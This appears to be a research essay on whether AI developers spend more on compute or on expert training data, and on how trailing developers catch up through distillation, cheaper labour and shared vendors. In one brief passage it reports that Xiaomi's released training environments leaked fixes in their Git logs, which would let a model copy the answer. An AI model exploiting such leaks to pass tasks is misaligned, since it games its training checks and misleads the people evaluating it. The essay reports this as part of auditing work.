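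In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate how much of developers' research compute spending goes to final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs from the number of calculations each model's training took and a range of chip prices, then compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table shows what Zhu and Kang's figure of 3.1 would become if it included all research compute and every developer spent the same share on final runs.

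| Developer and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Data cost ÷ research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.70 |

On this basis, spending on compute was 1.4 to 3.4 times spending on data. The upper part of the range is more likely, because MiniMax's high share depends on a guess about the training cost of one video model, which may have been from $5 million to $51 million.

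Zhu and Kang also report that data labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the labelling increase to Mercor, whose yearly revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, and don't expect such growth to continue. But Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor could account for at most about a tenth of an 88-fold rise in the total. The 88-fold figure is probably closer to an average of the companies' separate growth factors, and it is a poor measure of what developers spent.

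Zhu and Kang's two case studies give larger ratios, but these depend on an assumed price of $100 per example. MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 examples with $500,000 of compute. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the $360 of compute. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute at $10 per example. However, MiniMax didn't disclose what it paid, and its examples may not have come from people. At three cents each, the price of a generated coding task in SWE-smith, 140,000 examples would cost about $4,000. Even $14 million would be only a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

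More recent figures suggest a wider gap. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 figure. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year. The ratio of these two figures would be misleading because the companies differ in size and environments are only part of the data bill. But even if all of Mercor's revenue, which Sacra puts at a yearly rate of $3 billion, came from OpenAI, it would be less than a sixth of OpenAI's projected research compute spending.

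In an August 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that leading developers spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, depending on the company. Patel agreed that they spend overwhelmingly more on compute.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, arrive at a far higher figure for data because they price work that developers mostly don't pay for. For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated that paying people to write all the training text from scratch would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model, even at low wages. They argue that the people who wrote the books, articles and code deserve compensation. Their estimate doesn't measure what developers spend or what limits their progress,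 since the text already exists. It does show that what developers spend on data is a poor guide to its importance, because no language model could exist without text that costs them very little.

### Why a small bill can still matter

Patel made the same point with oil, which is about 1.5 per cent of GDP even though the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt replied that Patel had just cited a data company's high price as evidence that data matters, and that if spending shows importance, the much larger spending on compute should count for more.

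Both are right, but about different changes. A company that spends sensibly buys data and compute until the last dollar spent on each brings roughly the same gain. If its compute bill is 20 times its data bill, 1 per cent more compute is then worth about 20 times as much as 1 per cent more data. This reasoning covers only small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if all the data disappeared. It also fails if developers want more good data than vendors can deliver, because the last dollar spent on data would then bring a larger gain than the last dollar spent on compute.

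If developers could get no new expert data, progress would slow only a little at first, because they would still have the tasks they had already bought. It would slow more as models learned to solve those tasks, unless non-experts or software could write harder ones.

### How much compute a task uses

Data and compute are also complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) use this to estimate how much a developer should pay for a task. They wrote the post for Mechanize, which sells such tasks, so they had an interest in a high estimate.

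They start from the $15 that xAI charged for a million tokens of output from its model Grok 4. A developer that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output, so they treat this price as the cost of the compute. In August 2025, an attempt at a leading developer's training task took about 100,000 tokens. Attempts were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 attempts at each task,

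compute per task per training run = 500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480.

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the compute costs $2,400. Spending only $100 on the task itself would risk wasting some of that compute. If a better-written task made the same compute 10 per cent more productive, the developer should be willing to pay up to $240 more for it.

Some of the inputs look high. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but Guo and colleagues report 16 for that model, which would lower the cost to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. Greenblatt agrees that compute costs justify spending a good deal on tasks, but thinks the post overstates spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. Greenblatt estimates that a hard software task uses $10 to $1,000 of compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Many training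 tasks are smaller than the ones Mechanize had in mind and need less reasoning, and the price of a model's output can easily be three times the cost of the compute. Greenblatt concedes that much of the disagreement disappears if only the hardest software tasks are considered.

The amount of compute spent on a task determines how much its quality is worth. At 100,000 tokens per attempt and $5 per million tokens, 320 attempts use $160 of compute. A 10 per cent improvement is then worth only $16, so a task that costs over $1,000 is hard to justify unless the developer uses it many more times or the model learns something from it that it can't learn from cheaper tasks. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000, which are somewhat lower than that prediction but much closer to it than to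 three cents.

### Which is easier to get more of

Patel and Greenblatt agree that developers can expand compute more easily than expert data. Greenblatt expects spending on environments to stay at about a tenth of spending on compute for reinforcement learning, partly because companies already have an industrial process for buying more chips but not for getting good tasks. This fits what Barber and Denain heard about quality control. One researcher told them it is hard to find people to oversee the building of environments, and that someone has to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't just using language models.

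Spending on data can grow very fast, however. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times the 2025 rate, while OpenAI's research compute was on course to double. Mercor started from a much smaller base and may have won customers from Scale AI, so the whole data market probably grew more slowly. Revenue also doesn't measure how many of the extra tasks were good.

Compute is also limited. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Patel (no relation) that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the two companies took all of it, they could only triple the amount they get until more capacity was built. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, whereas a vendor can produce ten thousand tasks in about eleven weeks.

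The distinction is also less clear when models write the tasks, because a developer can then use compute to produce data. Denain and Wu count generating synthetic data as research compute. Patel and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how far synthetic data can replace experts.

### Patel's case for expert data

In August, Patel thought expert data was behind most recent progress. An industry that earns billions of dollars a year had turned the judgement of programmers, lawyers and others into demonstrations and environments, one field at a time. In Patel's view, improving GPT-3.5's coding in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts.

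Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* supports this with an argument about sample efficiency, or how much data a learner needs to become competent. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is about 50,000 to a million or more times as much. Dwarkesh Patel also estimates that each extra skill takes at least hundreds of experts writing examples and rubrics, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

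Neither evolution nor model size accounts for the gap between how much data people and models need. Evolution is often compared to a model's pretraining, but the human genome is about three gigabytes, far too small to hold the equivalent of a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes. Larger models do learn from less data, but the saving is small compared with a gap of thousands or millions of times. Using a standard formula that predicts performance from a model's size and data, Patel found that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data as an efficiently sized one.

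The comparison shows that models need many examples, but not that experts have to write them. Most of the trillions of tokens are pretraining text that nobody wrote to train models, and in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts.

Patel's better argument is that reinforcement learning can't build on a skill the model lacks completely, so such a skill may require demonstrations. But pretraining often supplies enough of the skill to start from, as it did for the precursor of DeepSeek-R1 in competition mathematics. Experts therefore matter most for work that is rare in or missing from public text, such as the unwritten routines of a particular office.

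### Greenblatt's case for methods and AI labour

Greenblatt accepts that environments are far better than in 2024, but attributes this to developers learning which environments they want and how to structure them, and to their using huge amounts of AI labour to build them. Greenblatt doubts that having only a quarter as much expert data would have made a large difference to AI research, and thinks most human labelling requires decent general judgement rather than more expertise than the model already has.

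Greenblatt also quantifies the claim, estimating that AI progress would be less than 25 per cent slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having experts make or label individual examples. No experiment backs this personal estimate, and it still allows expert data to have a large effect. At three-quarters of the usual speed, a year's progress would take sixteen months. For OpenAI, $100 million is about half a per cent of its projected spending on research compute in 2026, and a company with that budget would still buy the tasks it needed most. A delay approaching four months would be large for such a small part of the budget, which is close to what Patel meant by comparing data with oil.

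They disagree more sharply about transfer, which is how far training on one kind of work improves another. Greenblatt expects developers to train models in a very wide range of environments that require the models to work out what is going on and adapt. Such a model could learn an engineer's job at the chipmaker TSMC after arriving there, without having trained on TSMC's data. As an example of early progress, Greenblatt says a model given an hour with a large code base may now understand it about as well as a programmer does after a few weeks, though not as well as one does after two years. Patel replied that a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thinks a quick learner would do well after some time to practise and talk to people, because most fields are fairly shallow.

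The training experiments give each of them some support. Surge AI trained a model in a simulated customer-support company, and the model also improved at other office tasks, such as grading coursework. But one round of DeepSeek-R1's training on reasoning lowered its score on open-ended requests.

Greenblatt also argues that models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even in fields where their work is hard to check. That is true, but during the same years developers paid lawyers, doctors and writers to produce training data in those fields, so the improvement could have come from transfer, from the experts' data or from both.

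### What mathematics shows

Mathematics seems to be Greenblatt's best case. According to Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic doesn't seem to have hired many mathematicians to label data, yet its models keep getting better at the subject.

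This progress shows that models can go beyond what any expert could have demonstrated to them, but paid experts may have helped them get there. Developers were already buying mathematics work from vendors around 2024, and nobody has published how much that work contributed.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematical tasks are easy to create but don't transfer to other abilities as well as other tasks do. Even within mathematics, most of the gains are in problems with a definite solution. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Progress in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that models don't need more experts where results can be checked, but weak evidence about whether they need them for work such as legal memos or company strategy.

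### What Google got from Mechanize

Patel had cited the price of a reported deal between Google and Mechanize as evidence for the value of expert data. Business Insider had reported talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion (Patel said "close to $2 billion"). That is about $43 million per employee, based on the company size given in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). According to *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (鞭牛士Bianews, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million earlier in the year. The summary lists Patel among those investors, so Patel stood to gain from the company's success.

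Google hired staff from Mechanize instead of buying the whole company. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google had completed the deal by 12 September. Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. IT之家 gives no final price, so the $1.5 billion remains a figure from the negotiations.

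The talks still show that Google was willing to pay a great deal to improve its models' coding. But it would have paid for a few dozen people and a non-exclusive licence to their technology, and in the end it mainly hired engineers who know how to build good environments. That fits Greenblatt's claim that the scarce resource is knowing what to build. It also partly supports Patel, because Google apparently couldn't get this knowledge just by running more chips or asking its own models.

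### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November Patel announced a much shorter forecast, expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research rewards the skills that mathematics does even more, because it mostly involves trying many ideas and measuring which ones improve training.

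The essay also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because it used AI in research. This suggests that research labour limits progress too, along with data and compute. The finding doesn't show how fast models will improve at work that is hard to measure.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, Patel still calls data a big part of AI progress, but says that machine-learning researchers can make the improvements without being experts in anything else. This is much closer to Greenblatt's view than Patel's earlier position was.

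The evidence for this comes from an experiment by Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using different combinations of public training text and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute a model needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests to a twelfth. Switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it to a bit more than a quarter. Data therefore contributed more than model design. The text had improved mainly because researchers had collected more of the web and filtered it better.

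The result is weak evidence for a claim about experts, because the experiment covered only pretraining and didn't test data written by experts. Its largest runs also used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, and careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can make use of more mediocre text. The experiment shows that web data can be improved without experts, which was already known, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of a rubric about chest pain.

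Other writers use "data" just as broadly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains usually credited to better algorithms. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that this is largely true of the last three years, and that even the switch to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depended on good datasets. A developer can't use either argument to decide whether to hire more doctors, because an engineer who writes a better filter also counts as improving the data.

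Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize calculation, has a longer forecast. He sees around a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Comparing two ways to train a model

Greenblatt proposed a more direct test in the August debate. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, would build two post-training pipelines, both with access to internet text. One would use the best current methods with hardly any human experts, and the other would use the cruder methods of 2024 with a very large number of experts. Greenblatt expects the pipeline with current methods to do quite well.

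Greenblatt also cautions that the result depends on the starting model. If that model is weaker than Mythos 5, the pipeline without experts could succeed by passing on skills Mythos 5 already has, some of which may have come from experts. A fairer test would start with a model at least as strong as Mythos 5, so that the pipeline had to produce new skills.

The comparison also changes both the methods and the number of experts at once. If the pipeline with current methods did better, that would show that two years of better methods help more than many experts do, but not that experts add little today. To test that, the researchers would need a third pipeline that combines current methods with many experts. They could then measure what experts still contribute by comparing its results with those of the pipeline that uses current methods and few experts. All the pipelines would need the same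 amount of compute, and the final tests would have to include work such as legal advice, with specialists comparing the answers without knowing which pipeline produced them. Tests of mathematics and code alone would leave out the fields where Patel and Greenblatt disagree most.

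## How labour cost and creation time affect catching up

A developer that trails the leaders can catch up without repeating everything they paid for. It can commission its own tasks, buy tasks that a data vendor also sells to others, hire experts where wages are lower, use free datasets and environments, or distil a model that a leader has released. Depending on the method, ten thousand tasks cost from about $11 million down to about $10,000.

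| Route | Cost of ten thousand | Delay | What the developer can't get this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission new tasks | $11.1 million | Nearly 11 weeks | The leader's experience of which tasks work |
| Buy existing tasks from a shared vendor | $2.2–2.8 million | Days or weeks | Tasks that a rival has reserved |
| Hire where wages are lower | $0.4–2 million | Nearly 11 weeks, or more if quality is poor | Specialists in other countries' law or medicine |
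| Use open datasets and environments | Free, apart from checking | Days | Private working methods, or an advantage over others |
| Distil a released model | $10,000 | Days, but only after release | The experts' graders, or skills the model lacks |

The first row repeats the earlier estimate of $1,114 per task. The other costs are rough and rest on the assumptions explained below.

### Commissioned tasks and shared ones

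A follower that commissions its own tasks pays as much as the leader did and waits as long for them. It also has to find out which tasks improve a model, something the leader may have learned from failed pilots.

Buying existing tasks avoids most of the wait, and it costs less if the buyer doesn't need exclusive rights. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The $1,114 price in the example covers the full cost of a task with one sale, so it is closest to an exclusive price. A non-exclusive sale of the same task would be priced at about $223 to $279. At $250 per sale, the vendor needs three customers to cover the $743 it spends making the task, and with five it earns more than it would from one exclusive sale. The exclusive premium therefore roughly compensates the vendor for the repeat sales it gives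 up.

Old tasks may even suit a follower better than new ones. A leader drops a task when its model passes it too often, but a weaker model may still fail often enough to learn from it. A vendor that kept the right to resell the task can then sell it without paying an expert again. This may help explain why resold datasets are, according to Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that summarises reporting by Forbes, the vendors' most profitable product.

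Even a modest order of expert-written tasks can improve a model. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a guide in which Mercor reports training Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model with 397 billion weights, on 1,928 tasks by specialists. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. At $1,114 each, the training tasks would cost about $2.1 million. Mercor reported this result for its own product, and gains on other kinds of work may be smaller.

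Many environments aren't available to followers. According to Kourabi and Patel, who write for SemiAnalysis, most environment start-ups supply AI developers under exclusive contracts and focus on one to three customers. But an exclusive contract for particular tasks doesn't stop a rival from ordering similar tasks elsewhere.

### Hiring where wages are lower

Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task, or about $15 to $74 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. A task, such as showing how they would draft legal advice or assess a company's profitability, can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on an article in Rest of World. If checking, rejected drafts and a margin raise the price in the same proportion as in the earlier example, a finished task costs about $41 to $205.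 Alibaba and ByteDance would pay a third less, because they own the platforms and keep the margin.

A Chinese lawyer can write good tasks about Chinese contracts but usually not about American ones. Scarce combinations of skills cost more. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor advertised $70 to $80 an hour for bilingual experts in Chinese law with at least two years' practice in China. Leaders can also hire in countries with lower wages, so low wages help a follower catch up only if it has better access to the experts there.

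Cheap data can also turn out to be nearly worthless. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Workers labelled the first 5 per cent carefully and padded the rest. If only that 5 per cent is usable, each usable item costs 20 times the agreed price. Chinese developers now train models with and without each vendor's data to see whether it helps, and permanently drop vendors whose data is poor. These tests take time and compute, which offsets part of the saving from buying cheap data.

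Better Chinese data costs more. A record of how a real user worked sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($147 to $441). A complete record of a complex job across several programs sells for about 10,000 yuan ($1,470), which is more than the $1,114 American task in the example.

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel reported that Chinese venture capital firms were trying to set up local vendors that would undercut Western prices. By November, according to Z Finance, investors were valuing some Chinese data companies less than a year old at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. These valuations depend on rapid growth, since Z Finance puts China's total budget for advanced data at 1 billion to 2 billion yuan, or at most about $290 million.

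### Free tasks

Open material is most plentiful in programming. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The company Prime Intellect runs a hub where anyone can find open environments.

Free environments still need checking. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the records of changes to the code, which can let a model copy the fix. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking partners and donations for an environment-auditing project, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. Engineers can remove the leaked history with a script once they know it is there.

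Law and medicine have fewer open tasks. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are public, but a developer that trains on them can no longer use them as a fair test. Open material also helps a follower keep up but gives it no advantage, because everyone else can use it too.

### What ten thousand copied answers contain

Suppose a released model costs $50 per million tokens of output, and a follower collects one answer of 20,000 tokens to each of ten thousand requests:

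10,000 × 20,000 × ($50 ÷ 1,000,000) = $10,000.

This is less than a thousandth of the price of the commissioned tasks. The follower also needs ten thousand requests, which took half of the experts' writing time in the earlier example. But requests for imitation don't have to be too hard for the best models, so the follower can take them from its own users or have a model write them. Long tasks cost more to copy. Ten thousand answers cost $250,000 at 500,000 tokens per attempt, the length that Erdil and colleagues expected leading developers' training tasks to reach.

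A follower that copies a released model's answers doesn't get the tests and rubrics that the leader used. If the released model gets a fifth of 10,000 requests wrong, the follower trains on 2,000 wrong answers and has no independent way to find them. The follower also can't score its own model's attempts to see whether any are better than the copied answers.

However, a follower can recover part of the grader by asking the released model to turn each answer into a rubric, which adds only $500 at 1,000 tokens per rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with rubrics derived from expert answers did about as well as one trained with physicians' rubrics. The follower's rubrics will probably repeat any mistakes in the leader's model.

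Many followers may not use this option, because it requires reinforcement learning. A founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning, since large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up and adding more examples to imitate is easy. This fits Kourabi and Patel's estimate that in January, Alibaba was spending only about 5 per cent as much compute on post-training its Qwen models as on pretraining them. This evidence is thin, and Chinese developers may have changed their approach since.

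### The American charge and the Chinese defence

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

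The two sides are partly talking about different things. Distillation is standard, and DeepSeek openly uses it on its own models, but the American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model. That isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, a practice known as distillation. The review is good evidence that distillation is widespread, but such documents can't show how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called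 it one factor among several.

American companies can make distillation harder by restricting access, but a follower can switch to another model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports allegations that the two companies trained on output from OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Some access is also sold openly. Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026) reports that both companies confirmed they supply models to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. These sales show how hard it is to keep a commercial model away from competitors, though they don't mean that the units distil the models.

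### American vendors and Chinese developers

Chinese developers also buy from the vendors that supply the American leaders. Kourabi and Patel think Surge AI sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to its environments played a huge part in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They don't publish evidence for either claim, and the models could also have improved through distillation or the developers' own tasks.

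Later reports suggest that such sales are common. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported by EconoTimes. The estimate is third-hand, because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said executives at Tencent and ByteDance had given it to them. It comes to an average of about $83 million per developer for all kinds of labelling, less than a tenth of what Anthropic had discussed spending on environments alone.

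However, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, visited several Chinese developers and reports in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Lambert, 2026) that they prefer to build their own data for reinforcement learning. *The data industry is still immature* says they do so because they have found outside data to be of relatively poor quality. The reports are consistent if the developers build most of their environments and buy other kinds of data, but the $500 million isn't broken down by type.

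In December 2026 the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor, publicly criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a Forbes report. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and rejected the accusation that Mercor had helped them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

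The accusation could mean that Mercor resold tasks OpenAI had reserved for itself, or that it sold a rival the standard tasks it offers to everyone. Either would help the rival, but only the first would give it exclusive work that OpenAI had paid for. EconoTimes reports that the research newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, but that doesn't show whether Mercor had made them for another customer.

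The size of the business is also unclear. Roko's Basilisk, again relaying Forbes, puts the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at about 2 per cent, which is $40 million a year at June's yearly rate of $2 billion. A share of less than 1 per cent, at the $3 billion yearly rate that Sacra estimates for October, is under $30 million. Either Chinese sales fell by at least a quarter or the two figures count different things. Both amounts are small for Mercor, but $30 million would buy a follower about 27,000 tasks at $1,114 each.

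Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. American politicians may prevent that. Representative Michael McCaul has warned vendors to stop working for China if they want US government contracts. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) treats his warning as a sign of weakness. Dagher (2026) points out in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US policy has concentrated on chips and ignored the data vendors, and argues that the government could stop the sales under existing law. A ban would stop Chinese developers from buying data from US vendors, but they could still hire their own experts and distil released models.

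Tasks can also reach competitors through theft. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, a hacking group claimed in March 2026 to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor and allegedly offered to sell it non-exclusively for $1 million. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. It is not known how much of the stolen material was training data rather than contractors' personal details.

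### Does a short lag show that data drives progress?

In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel uses the speed of catching up as evidence that data drives AI progress. Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can easily distil data through a public model, Patel argues, but they can't extract training tricks, design details or hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). If those had produced most of the progress, catching up should be harder.

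Even a four-month lag makes a sizeable difference in capability. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks less than half as long, or about 12 hours when the leader reaches 27 hours. The Epoch figure may be out of date. Dagher writes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in summer 2026, came close to the leading American models, which is consistent with a short lag but doesn't show how many months it is.

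The main weakness of Patel's argument is that distillation copies a model's behaviour, whatever produced it. If a leader improves its model through a better design, without buying new data, a follower can still train on the improved answers without learning about the design. So even if distillation fully explains the short lag, the leader's progress could have come from data, methods or compute.

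Followers can also learn many of the newer methods from published work such as the DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO papers, without distilling another model. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, thinks methods matter a great deal. He estimates that the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020 would now produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4.

People carry unpublished methods with them when they change jobs. Li Kuan, the founder of the Chinese data company UniPat, was previously responsible for much of the training and training data work at Qwen, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Someone with that experience knows which kinds of data were worth making and can use that knowledge to supply other developers. This move took place within China, so it shows how know-how can spread but not that such moves explain the lag behind American companies.

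Compute also affects catching up. Chinese companies can legally rent Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). This access matters because they rarely pretrain large models on Chinese chips (Ho, 2026, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*). Lambert found them desperate for more Nvidia chips. They seem to have enough compute to follow closely, though more might bring them closer.

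Because so many explanations fit the short lag, it is only weak evidence for Patel's. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lag of about four months has an 80 per cent chance if data drives most progress, and a 60 per cent chance if methods do but spread through papers and staff. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance that data is the main driver from 50 to 57 per cent. The lag would strongly support Patel's explanation only if the second figure were low, which is hard to defend given how much research is published.

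The lag may be longer than it looks. Z Finance reports that Chinese data companies sell reworded benchmark questions, and practice sets derived from the same sources as well-known benchmarks, to help developers raise their scores. Comparing public models also leaves out the stronger ones that leaders haven't released.

The US government and American AI companies are tightening Chinese developers' access to chips and to models at the same time, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If Chinese developers fall further behind, either restriction could be the cause. If only access to models had changed, a longer lag would have shown that distillation was important.

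### How long a lead in expert data lasts

How long a leader stays ahead depends on how its rivals can acquire the same skill. Suppose a leader receives ten thousand exclusive legal tasks, trains and tests a model for eight weeks, and uses it internally for another six before releasing it. A follower that distils the model needs perhaps one week to collect its answers and eight to train on them, so it acquires much of the skill nine weeks after the release. If the follower can't distil the model and has to order similar tasks after the release, it needs nearly eleven weeks to get the tasks and eight to train, or about 19 weeks in total. If the vendor had sold the tasks to both companies, the follower could have trained on them at the same time as the leader.

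In this example, exclusivity costs the leader an extra $8.3 million to $8.9 million. That is a little under $1 million per week of lead after release if rivals can distil the model, and less than half that if they can't, so leaders have a stronger reason to pay for exclusive tasks when they can prevent distillation. 周 writes that access to exclusive, effective data almost directly decides each round of competition between models. That overstates the importance of such data for skills that rivals can copy in nine weeks, though nine weeks may be enough to win customers.

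The lead lasts longer when a skill is hard to see in a model's answers. A follower can collect thousands of contract summaries, but it can't learn a particular hospital's unwritten routines unless it knows to ask about them and the model's answers include them. Leaders can also delay copying by not releasing a model. Kannegieter notes that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its potential for cyberattacks. Withholding a model for any reason prevents rivals from distilling it, but the developer also gives up the revenue from selling access.

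The leader keeps its graders and can reuse them on its next model, as long as that model still makes mistakes on the tasks. A follower that only imitates has to wait for the leader's next release to improve again. It can avoid this wait by distilling first and then buying or writing tasks that its distilled model still fails. It can then spend its expert hours on work that the leader's model hasn't mastered either.
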